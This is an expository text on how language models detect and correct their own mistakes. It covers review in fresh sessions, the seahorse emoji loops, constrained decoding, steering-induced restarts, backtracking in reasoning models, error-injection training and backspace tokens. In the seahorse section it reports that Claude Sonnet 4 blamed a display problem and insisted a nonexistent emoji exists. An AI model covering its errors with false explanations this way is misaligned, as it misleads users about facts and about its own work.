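### Review in a fresh session

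If models correct other people's errors more readily than their own, one remedy is to show them their own work as if it came from someone else. Song (2026) tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. The model wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song added five errors to each. The model then reviewed the work in either the original session or a new one.

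| Type of review | Share of errors found | Share of findings that matched an error | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| New session, text and original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

All figures are percentages, and F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Reviews in a new session scored clearly higher than second reviews in the old session, although the language of the reviews also differed between these two conditions. The 1.5-point gap between reviews in a new session and single reviews in the old session could be due to chance.

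The first version of Song's paper reported an advantage there too. Song withdrew that conclusion after finding that it came from the first of three runs. Song also excluded one run of same-session reviews because its records might not have been the model's unedited output. Including that run would have made the advantage statistically significant.

A single review in the old session found about as many errors as one in a new session, although Song expected the new session to help because the model would no longer treat the text as its own. Unlike a prefill, a review request begins a new turn and includes an instruction to look for mistakes. Once a model has that instruction, it may matter little who wrote the text. The model still missed more than 70% of the inserted errors under all four conditions.

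## When no next token fits what the model has begun to say

A model that has written *The answer is 3* can still go on to give the right answer, because one exists, but some beginnings have no correct continuation. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) recounts that in September 2025 a user posted a conversation in which ChatGPT failed to recognize that there is no seahorse emoji, and people began asking other models about the emoji.

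Tangermann collected some of the results in *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*. ChatGPT answered yes, offered a string of sea animals and a horse, and kept retracting its choices, as in "oops, no wait, that's unicorn". In another run, it announced a "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", which was again a unicorn. Claude Sonnet 4 offered a unicorn and then a wave, and retracted both.

Unicode, the standard that defines the characters computers exchange, has never included a seahorse emoji. *What's New In Unicode 18.0* (Broni, 2026) highlights new emoji including a pickle and a lighthouse, but not a seahorse.

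### Why the models said yes

The model's first mistake is to believe that a seahorse emoji exists, as many people do. Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), the best-known analysis, suggests that models may have learned this from people who misremember such an emoji, or may have generalized from the many sea animals that do have one. The same passage, which duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes, adds that a formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

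Tangermann blames the models' eagerness to please. That might help explain the *yes*, but not why the model then produces a fish or a unicorn, or why it immediately takes it back.

### How "seahorse" plus "emoji" becomes a fish

Vogel looked inside the network with the logit lens. This technique takes a state from an intermediate layer and applies the output layer to it early, as if the remaining layers didn't exist, to see which tokens it would favour. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, gives a detailed account of the findings. When the model is about to produce the emoji:

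1. The later layers build a state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". For an emoji that exists, this kind of combination leads to the right output.
2. The output layer compares that state with the vector of every token in the vocabulary.
3. No token matches the whole combination, so the highest score goes to one that matches part of it, such as a fish or a horse.

The comparison in the second step is a dot product. If $h$ is the final state and $u_w$ is the output vector of token $w$, then

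$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h)}{\sum_{v} \exp(u_v \cdot h)}$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so some token gets chosen however badly they all fit. Suppose, in a toy version, that vectors have only three numbers, for "emoji", "sea" and "horse", and that the state is $(2, 1, 1)$:

| Token | Vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 42% |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 42% |
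| The word *seahorse* | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 16% |

A seahorse emoji, with the vector $(1, 1, 1)$, would score 4 and get 53% of the probability. Without it, the other tokens share all the probability. Small differences between models would be enough to break the tie between fish and horse, and Spicker reports that different models gave different wrong emojis.

The logit lens, like the probes that found rhymes at the line break, can't show that the model uses what a state contains. Here the outputs give some evidence that it does, since fish, horses and unicorns each match part of the request.

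No sequence of tokens would display a seahorse emoji, because Unicode hasn't assigned one a code. Spicker describes the problem as a gap in the model's vocabulary, but many models can write a rare character as several tokens, just as they can spell a rare word in pieces.

### Why the error shows only after the model writes it

The fish emoji becomes input only after the model has produced it. Attention can then compare the fish with the word *seahorse* earlier in the text, and a phrase like *no, that's a fish* becomes probable.

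Planning ahead doesn't help much when the planned output doesn't exist. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have *rabbit* ready at the line break because it can write that word. A model that prepares "seahorse emoji" while writing *yes* has a plan that looks just as complete, but there is no such emoji, and this becomes apparent only at the output layer.

A model can learn that there is no seahorse emoji just as it learns any other fact, and then it never starts a sentence it can't finish. Spicker therefore goes too far in concluding that models have no mechanism for detecting the gap. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered no straight away. Google's AI Mode did the same when Tangermann tried it.

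The models may retract the fish, rather than carry on as if it were a seahorse, because statements followed by corrections are common in training text, as a commentator quoted by Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* points out. Training on reasoning may have strengthened this tendency. In an essay that appears in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, Maini (2025) used the seahorse question to trace when OpenAI's models had started "thinking out loud" without a separate reasoning stage, and connected the change to their training data. This fits Tsui's finding that texts by reasoning models contain far more words like *Wait* than ordinary training examples do.

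### Why some runs end and others loop

The model can retract either the emoji it just wrote or its claim that a seahorse emoji exists. If it retracts only the emoji, the next position again requires a token for "seahorse" plus "emoji", the output layer still has no match, and the model writes another animal. Spicker notes that the model typically corrects only the emoji, for example by identifying it as a dolphin, and leaves the original claim alone.

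Suppose the model gives up the claim with probability $q$ after each wrong emoji. It then writes $1/q$ wrong emojis on average, and the chance of more than $n$ is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.25$, the average is four, and about one run in 300 goes past 20. Tangermann mentions runs with dozens and even hundreds of emojis, so in those runs $q$ must have been much lower or have fallen with repeated attempts.

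$q$ could plausibly rise or fall with each failure. Each failure is evidence that the emoji doesn't exist, which should raise $q$. In heise's test, GPT-5 eventually reached the right answer and suggested combining existing emojis instead. But each failure also extends a pattern of guess and retraction, and language models are good at continuing patterns. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* by Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 models collapse into repetition on long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations, in up to 95% of attempts. Some of these lists degrade until every entry is the same. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) reports that open reasoning models often loop at low temperature, and that larger models tend to loop less.

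A third possibility is that the model explains its errors in a way that preserves the false claim. After producing the unicorn and wave emojis, Claude Sonnet 4 apologized for not displaying emojis reliably and said that the seahorse was definitely in the standard set.

### Leading questions to newer models

Newer models have given mixed answers. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonar Pro stated that there is no seahorse emoji, while Kimi K2.5 supplied a squid as if it were one. All six models in the debate still voted to "present the seahorse emoji", one of only two options. Another debate on the same site was about the design of different companies' seahorse emojis. According to an objection from Sonar Pro, Claude Opus called Claude's own "clean and elegant".

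These questions invite a model to play along, so they are a poor test of what it would answer if a user simply asked whether the emoji exists. Stronger models than these also now exist. Even a correct answer to the plain question would be weak evidence today, because the seahorse has become famous. Gemini's answer to heise already mentioned the online discussion. A fairer test would use another emoji that people wrongly remember but nobody has written about.

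### When a program forbids the natural ending

The seahorse is an unusual case, but software often creates similar dead ends on purpose. When a program needs an answer in a fixed format, such as an entry from a list or a valid piece of code, it can block every token that would break the format, so the model chooses only among the rest. This guarantees an output in the right format, but it can badly distort which output the model produces.

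Suppose a model is filling in the location of a company's head office on a form that accepts only *New Delhi* or *Boston*. The model's most probable answer is *New York*, which isn't on the list. Its first word is *New* with probability 0.9 and *Boston* with probability 0.1. After *New*, it gives *Delhi* a probability of 0.01. After *Boston*, it ends the answer with probability 0.9 and otherwise adds something the form doesn't accept, such as the state.

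The program allows *New* because it is a legal beginning. Once the model has written *New*, the program blocks *York*, and *Delhi* is the only token left.

| Answer | Probability without the restriction | Share of legal answers | Share when the program blocks tokens one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Delhi* | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9.1% | 90% |
| *Boston* | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 90.9% | 10% |

The model assigns *Boston* ten times the probability of *New Delhi*, yet *New Delhi* ends up in the form nine times out of ten. If the most probable token were always chosen, *New Delhi* would end up there every time. It is also a valid entry, so there is no sign that the model got stuck.

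To see where the error comes from, let $g(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely from that beginning, would end up with a legal output. The correct probability for the next token, given that the whole output must be legal, is

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, \text{legal}) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\, \frac{g(x_1, \dots, x_{t+1})}{g(x_1, \dots, x_t)}$$

For *New*, this gives $0.9 \times 0.01 / 0.099 \approx 9.1\%$. Blocking tokens one at a time is equivalent to setting $g$ to 1 whenever a legal ending exists, however improbable. The model's original probabilities account for likely endings, as the chain rule requires, but those are endings of unrestricted text. The program removes most of the endings that made *New* a likely start but leaves the probability of *New* unchanged.

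### Getting the right proportions back

The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely and throw away illegal answers. The legal answers then appear in exactly the proportions the model gave them relative to one another. In the example, this takes about ten attempts per legal answer, which is manageable. If only one draft in a million satisfies a long and strict format, it takes about a million attempts, which is too many to be practical.

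A program can instead keep blocking tokens and record how much probability was left at each step. Every run that begins with *New* gets a weight of 0.01, because only 1% of the probability was left at the second token, and every run that begins with *Boston* gets 0.9. Out of 1,000 runs, about 900 say *New Delhi*, with a total weight of 9, and 100 say *Boston*, with a total weight of 90. Picking a run in proportion to its weight therefore gives *New Delhi* 9 times in 99, which is correct. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights during generation. It extends several runs at once, and regularly drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. With too few runs the proportions are still off, since a small batch may not contain *Boston*.

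The program can also use its dead ends to adjust the probabilities in later runs. After one run through *New*, it has found that at most 1% of the probability there leads to a legal answer, so next time it multiplies the 0.9 by 0.01. If it hasn't tried *Boston* yet, it still counts everything after *Boston* as legal, so the chance of *New* becomes $0.009/(0.009 + 0.1) \approx 8.3\%$. This settles at 9.1% once the program has tried *Boston* too. The method works well when the same restriction and prompt come up repeatedly, but a long format has far too many beginnings to explore.

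All three remedies leave the model alone and put the search in the program around it. It is cheaper to put the permitted answers in the prompt, so that the model can take them into account before it writes *New*. None of this helps if the right answer isn't on the list. The form needs an entry such as *other*, for the same reason that a model asked for a seahorse emoji needs to be able to say that there isn't one. (A model that could delete *New* would have a further way out.)

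### Models that restart while something pushes them off topic

When a model retries the seahorse emoji, whatever caused the first error is still there. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics, and at every token they strengthened a feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response wherever the tested model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt separately.

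In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

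Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of its 4,877 responses, and it started again and did better in 3.8% of all responses. For Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models, the rate of starting again and doing better was below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. The difference between models may be due to size or training, and the count leaves out cases where a model drifts back to the topic without saying so.

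A restart could mean that the model detects the interference in its own states. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues turned the steering off and gave the same model the off-topic beginnings as prefills. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched runs with steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, just as reading the fish is enough to trigger *no, wait*. Steering also made restarts less successful. Only about half led to a better answer, compared with about 95% without steering.

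It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues used 447 recoveries to compare how relevant the model's text was under continued steering. Relevance scored 8.7 when there was no on-topic text to build on, 30.4 when the text followed an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own restart. They conclude that recent on-topic words account for only about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because the restarts came from runs in which the model had recovered, whereas the other continuations might or might not stay on topic.

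McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in restarting. They paired the model's normal answers with either the right question or a wrong one, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, with little change in the quality of first attempts. Zeroing random features that were similarly active didn't reduce successful restarts. On 20 new questions, zeroing the 26 cut successful restarts by 30% to 45%. The features evidently contribute, but most restarts happen without them, and about half of the 26 are more active when the answer is *on* topic, so the researchers don't claim to have found a circuit that monitors the model's output.

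Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. Training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without a higher success rate. Tsui's training worked better on the same 8B model, but the errors in that study were only words in the context. In the steering experiments, the steering continued after every restart, and the self-correction examples had contained nothing like it.

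## Written backtracking in reasoning models

Starting again is more likely to help with puzzles and mathematics problems than with the seahorse emoji, because a solution exists and a failed attempt can narrow the search for it. In their long reasoning, reasoning models often write an attempt, write that it failed, and continue from an earlier step. The failed attempt stays in the context.

### A Countdown puzzle with two dead ends

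In the game of Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target, using each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example, to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. In shortened form, the written search looks like this:

```
Target 10, numbers 2, 3, 5
Try 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10
    3 + 10 = 13, no
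    10 − 3 = 7, no
Back to 2, 3, 5
Try 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6
    5 + 6 = 11, no
    6 − 5 = 1, no
Back to 2, 3, 5
Try 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5
    5 + 5 = 10, solved
```

The first move looks perfect, since it makes 10 straight away, but it leaves the 3 unused. (The search skips moves like 3 × 10 that overshoot badly.)

To backtrack, the model writes the starting numbers again. As it writes later lines, it can attend to both the new copy and the failed attempt, so it has to give 2, 3 and 5 more weight than the 3 and 10 it wrote a few lines earlier. This is the same problem that Guo and colleagues found with outdated values.

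With three numbers, there are 48 possible sequences of operations, because the first step has three pairs and four operations for each, and the second has one pair and four operations. With four numbers, there are 6 × 4 × 48 = 1,152. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) reports that a written search with five numbers can take 60,000 tokens.

### Learning from other people's dead ends

Ordinary text contains few examples of written backtracking. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that people usually delete mistakes they notice while writing an article, so readers never see them.

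One remedy is to include wrong turns in the training data. *Stream of Search (SoS)* did this with 500,000 Countdown searches generated by 12 simple search strategies. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target. According to a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the resulting model was 25% more accurate than models trained only on the best solutions.

Ye and colleagues put mistakes into the pretraining data. They generated school-style problems in which some quantities depend on others and must be computed after them. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity too early. In what they call retry data, a solution might begin to define a school's total number of backpacks, give a special token that means "go back", and then define the number of classrooms first.

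All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on retry data had fewer problems to learn from, but they still did better. The training problems had at most 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, retry data with a false-start rate of 50% raised accuracy from 78% to 94%.

Training on text that contains false starts need not teach a model to make them. If a step has two correct beginnings and eight wrong ones, and half of the steps begin wrongly, each correct beginning has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. A model that favours probable tokens therefore still begins correctly. Models trained with a false-start rate of 20% went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The mistakes give the model practice at continuing from just after a wrong beginning, a position that error-free text never contains. Cundy and Ermon argued that the usual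 loss leaves a model's behaviour undetermined at such positions.

Detecting mistakes was easier than fixing them. In models trained only on correct solutions, probes could detect about 60% of mistakes as soon as the model had written the name of the wrong quantity. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has many quantities to consider before it writes the name, and can concentrate on one afterwards. The signal the probes detected resembles the one Yang and Jia found after wrong answers, which controlled whether a model retracted them. But when a program responded to detected mistakes by returning to the previous sentence and sampling again, accuracy on problems of the same length rose only from 78% to 80%.

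The ability to correct mistakes was also hard to add after pretraining. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights, did not significantly improve a model pretrained on text without mistakes. Training all the weights worked, but it took as much text as the original pretraining.

The mistakes don't have to be realistic, at least in this artificial setting. Ye and colleagues also made fake mistakes by taking a later step of the correct solution and inserting it too early. At a rate of 10%, these raised accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems from 78% to 88%. At 50%, accuracy fell to 55%, perhaps because some of the inserted steps were valid and the model learned to abandon them.

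### Rewarding only the result

Reinforcement learning needs no written examples of going back. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained from a base model with rewards for only two things, a correct final answer and the required format. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

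$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

When an answer takes a wrong turn, backtracks and ends correctly, every token in it gets a positive advantage, so training makes both the wrong turn and the backtracking more probable. Over many answers, though, wrong turns also appear in failures, and backtracking should be more common in successes, so training can favour backtracking without a rule that specifically rewards it.

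During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point the word *wait* suddenly became much more common, which DeepSeek-AI calls an "aha moment". The timing doesn't show how much of the improvement came from backtracking. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce a large increase in backtracking. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), it raised backtracking only from 5.6% to 6.4% of reasoning steps, while checking of results rose from 5.3% to 8.1%.

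### Habits the base model needs first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two base models of the same size identical training on Countdown. Both started out poor at it, but after training Qwen2.5 3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 3B about 30%.

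"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" examined Qwen's and Llama's answers for four behaviors: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, and its improvement during training coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking. Later in training, Qwen mostly stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one solution after another until one worked.

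To test whether the habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen or did better. Solutions of the same length filled with placeholder tokens didn't help, so length alone didn't explain the improvement. Solutions that showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer helped as much as correct ones. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text that a larger model had selected for these habits and rewritten. Training on similar text without the habits didn't have this effect.

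This is good evidence that a model's starting habits affect what it gains. It is weaker evidence about backtracking in particular, because every example set with real reasoning included backtracking, so checking alone might have worked as well. The main comparison also covers only two small models and one game, in which trying things out is nearly the whole task.

Prompting a model to backtrack is a poor substitute for training it to do so. *ReFlect* (2026) reports that when two models, one from Qwen and one from Llama, were told to reflect on their progress, the reflection changed their approach in one of 120 runs, and that run only replaced one wrong answer with another. Most of the Qwen model's reflections were stock phrases such as "No contradictions with earlier steps."

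### Why invented errors are poor practice

Inserting errors into correct solutions takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether training on such solutions is enough to teach models to correct their own errors. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four errors. For example, a wrong carry might turn the sum 9872 + 86380 into 106252 instead of 96252. The next line announced a mistake, and the line after that gave the correct sum. They left the wrong step out of the loss, so the models were trained to announce and correct the error but not to write it.

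On multiplication, this raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points over training on clean solutions. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points in two of the models and nothing in the third. Wu, Kapur and colleagues then cut solutions off just after an error and counted how often the trained model announced it. Some of the errors were inserted ones, and the others were natural ones that a copy of the model trained on clean solutions had made. These are three of the results, in percent:

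| Model and task | Inserted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

Even where recognition held up best, correction did not. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted multiplication errors and 40% of the natural ones.

On multiplication, the inserted errors matched the models' own errors well, which counts against the obvious explanation that they were the wrong sort. When Wu, Kapur and colleagues drew 10,000 inserted errors at the place where a model had gone wrong, the model's exact error was among them more than 95% of the time.

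An inserted error usually falls on a step that the model would have got right, so its own calculation gives a different result from the written one. Natural errors fall on steps where that calculation goes wrong, and if the model checks a step in much the same way as it computed it, the check will produce the same error. This would also explain why, when a model wrote that it had made a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

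In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own errors, which change as it does. Wu, Kapur and colleagues think this is why it works better, though they ran no reinforcement learning. Their "natural" errors also came from a sister model, so the trained model might not have made all of them. Still, their result helps explain the others. Retry data worked when Ye and colleagues trained on it at the scale of pretraining, with false starts like those their models made. Tsui's reasoning examples also worked, although the test errors weren't the model's own. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that training models on their own critiques improved correction, with little gain for models of 1.5 billion parameters.

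### How often a second look changes the answer

Words like *wait* in a reasoning text don't prove that the model is correcting anything. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They marked every point where a model reached a possible answer and treated the text after the first such point as reflection.

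More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates the effect of reflection, because most first answers were already right. If a model's first answer is right 75% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means it corrected at least 14% of its wrong answers. The count also leaves out any backtracking before the first answer. In the Countdown search, the model backtracks both times before it has an answer to propose, and it would not have found one otherwise.

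Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, conclude more harshly that later solutions do more harm than good. When Qwen3 32B was tested on AIME 2025, later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in 7.1% of cases and went wrong after a right one in 13.0%, excluding cases where both the first and later solutions were right. Harm was more common than correction in all ten combinations of model and test.

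This conflicts with the small net gain in Kang and colleagues' results. The two studies used mostly different models and seem to measure different things. Kang and colleagues compare the first answer with the final one, while Jiang and colleagues compare the first solution with later ones. A model that writes a bad second solution can still submit its first, so some of the harm Jiang and colleagues found may not affect the final answer. Neither result suggests that reflection after a complete answer improves accuracy much.

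Written backtracking may be more useful as training material than as a way to correct answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on reasoning texts that stopped at either the first possible answer or the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the longer texts. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The models apparently learned more about solving problems from several routes to the same answer.

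### One long search or many short attempts

A model that can find an answer by backtracking might find it with less computation by starting over several times. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, using four-number Countdown and hard 9×9 Sudoku. They trained one small model on complete written searches, and it wrote one long search for each puzzle. They trained another only on correct solutions, and it wrote many short attempts, while a program checked whether any was right. With the same amount of computation, the short attempts did better on Countdown and the long search did better on Sudoku.

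A long search needs more attention computation than several short attempts with the same total number of tokens. Attention compares pairs of positions, so a text of 4,096 tokens needs 16 times as much attention computation as one of 1,024. Four attempts of 1,024 tokens each therefore need a quarter as much as a single search of 4,096.

The searching model had also learned the weaknesses of its training searches, which solved only 57% of the puzzles. It made mistakes on much the same puzzles as they did, and a larger model did no better because there was little left to learn from that data. The searching model also wrote down steps it could have done internally. When Qin and colleagues trained it on searches that left out one step each time, it did about as well as the model with short attempts.

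After reinforcement learning, the model trained on example searches was no longer limited to imitating them. It solved nearly 70% of Countdown puzzles, more than those searches had. The other model also improved, solving a little over 40% on the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones no longer helped much.

Sudoku favours the long search because its solutions have many more steps than Countdown's. If each step has an even chance of being right and the model notices a wrong one immediately, going back one step at a time takes two tries per step on average. Starting afresh takes $2^n$ attempts on average for $n$ steps, because every step must be right in the same attempt. For the three steps of Countdown, that means 6 single-step tries against 8 full attempts. For a Sudoku with 60 empty cells, it means 120 tries against about $10^{18}$ full attempts.

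Real mistakes rarely show up so quickly. In the example puzzle, 2 × 5 = 10 looks like success until the 3 is left over. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyze what happens when the model has to work out after a failure which step was wrong. In their model of the process, each time the text marks a step $a$ as wrong, the step's score falls by a fixed amount $\eta$:

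$$\text{score}(a) = \text{score}_0(a) - \eta \times (\text{number of times marked wrong})$$

Each mark multiplies the odds of taking that step again by $e^{-\eta}$. A mark on an earlier step affects more sequences. In four-number Countdown, ruling out a first move eliminates 48 of the 1,152 sequences, while ruling out a final move eliminates only one.

Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model can find its earliest mistake reasonably often, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps and the number of options per step. This holds even when the chance of success in a single attempt shrinks exponentially. If the model finds mistakes only in the second half of each attempt, then on a problem with $n$ steps it is no more likely to get the first step right after $2^{n/2}$ failed attempts. For 40 steps, that is about a million attempts.

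The proof assumes that marking a step as wrong makes the model less likely to repeat it, which is doubtful for real models. In most of the models Ding tested, a retracted *Thursday* still had some influence, and the models in the error-injection study labeled their mistakes as wrong and then repeated them. Wolf and colleagues show that if marking a wrong step raises its score, the chance of success goes down.

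They also stopped reasoning models at various points while solving AIME 2025 problems and measured how often the models could still reach the right answer. Passages of self-correction sometimes lowered that chance and sometimes raised it a lot, so some written backtracking does help the model reach the right answer, even if much of it doesn't.

### How much of a failed attempt to keep

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, used the same kind of measurement on failed attempts. They cut each of Qwen3 4B's wrong solutions to AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and had the model write 16 new endings from every cut. In the examples they show, the model often reached the right answer from early cuts, but at some point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low for all later cuts.

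This may mean that the model can still go back in principle, but that the text it has written makes it likely to continue the same way. However, Jeon and colleagues limited the total length of each answer, including the part they kept, so late cuts left less room for a new ending. That must account for some of the drop. Correct beginnings have the opposite effect. In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), a model trained on written Countdown searches succeeded more often when it was given more of a correct solution.

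Jiang and colleagues found a similar decline using a different method. They told Qwen3 8B, partway through its reasoning, that an early step was wrong. When they did this during the first solution, the model actually corrected the step 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, when much more of the text depended on that step, it refused to correct it in 31.1% of cases, and in 64.2% it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the error.

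In Jeon and colleagues' tests, adding *Wait*, *Hmm*, *turtle* or an instruction to try another way at the cut barely changed the success rate. In Tsui's benchmark, by contrast, adding *Wait* removed most of the blind spot. The models there did not usually reason at length, and many had stopped after a wrong answer. A reasoning model already writes *wait* often and keeps going without a prompt.

The same instructions worked much better as a new message from the user, possibly in part because a new turn ends the old line of reasoning. If the cut fell inside the model's reasoning, Jeon and colleagues closed the reasoning section before adding the message.

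A correction method based on this uses one small network to pick out answers that are probably wrong and another to choose where to cut them. The program discards everything after the cut and adds the message *Resolve this concisely.* Average accuracy across four reasoning models and six mathematics tests was 55.3%, compared with 37.1% when the models made more attempts instead.

The tight length limit explains much of that gain. One model, a version of Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, often hit the limit, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.8% to 43.8%. When Jeon and colleagues doubled the limit, their method's lead over the best competing correction method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9. But under the original limit, cutting a failed attempt at the chosen point also beat discarding it and starting again, so the beginnings of failed attempts were often worth keeping.

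## Models that can delete or replace what they have written

Jeon and colleagues used a separate program to cut off the end of a failed attempt. Other researchers have trained language models to delete text themselves. Some of these models still write from left to right but have an extra action for deleting. Others, called diffusion models, fill in a whole passage over several steps, and some of them can change any word until the passage is finished.

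Removing words from the output doesn't always remove them from the model's context. In several of these systems, the user never sees the discarded words, but the model can still attend to them while it writes the replacement, just as it can when it corrects itself in visible text.

### Why deleting from the end is cheap

If a left-to-right model has written *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* and needs to insert a comma after *hunted*, it has to compute the comma's state and recompute the states of the six tokens after it, because each state depends on what comes before it. Removing *woods*, or all of *ran into the woods*, requires no recomputation, because no earlier state depended on those words.

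Cundy and Ermon show that adding a token at the end and removing tokens from the end are the only edits that never require the model to recompute other states. Other edits may cause only a short delay, because a transformer can process several positions at once, but the model still has to do the extra computation.

The drawback of a backspace is that it can't remove an early mistake without also removing everything after it. To replace *hunted* with *slept*, the model would have to delete seven tokens and then write the last six again.

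### Teaching a model to use a backspace

Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon inserted a random token followed by a backspace at random points in the training text. At each of these points, the model learns to predict the right token rather than the random one, then receives the random token and learns to delete it.

Training must also hide deleted text from the model, or the model would learn to rely on text that it won't have when generating. For example, if the training sequence is *the*, *dear*, backspace, *deer*, the input becomes *the dear the deer*. The second *the* has the same position number as the first, and an attention mask hides the first two words from everything after them, so the model predicts *deer* as if it had never read *dear*.

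They also replaced the usual loss, which gives no weight to texts that never occur in the data. In simplified form, let $d(s)$ be how often a partial text $s$ occurs in the data and $m(s)$ how often the model produces it. The new loss is designed to minimize

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s \frac{\big(d(s) - m(s)\big)^2}{d(s) + m(s)}$$

If a partial text never occurs in the data, $d(s)$ is zero and its term is $m(s)/2$, so the penalty grows with how often the model writes that text. Estimating this penalty during training requires texts that the model has written.

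Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in three ways. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, and the best score is 1.

| Training | MAUVE | Multiplication problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.85 | 49% |
| Usual loss, with backspace examples | 0.84 | 50% |
| New loss, with backspace examples | 0.91 | 56% |

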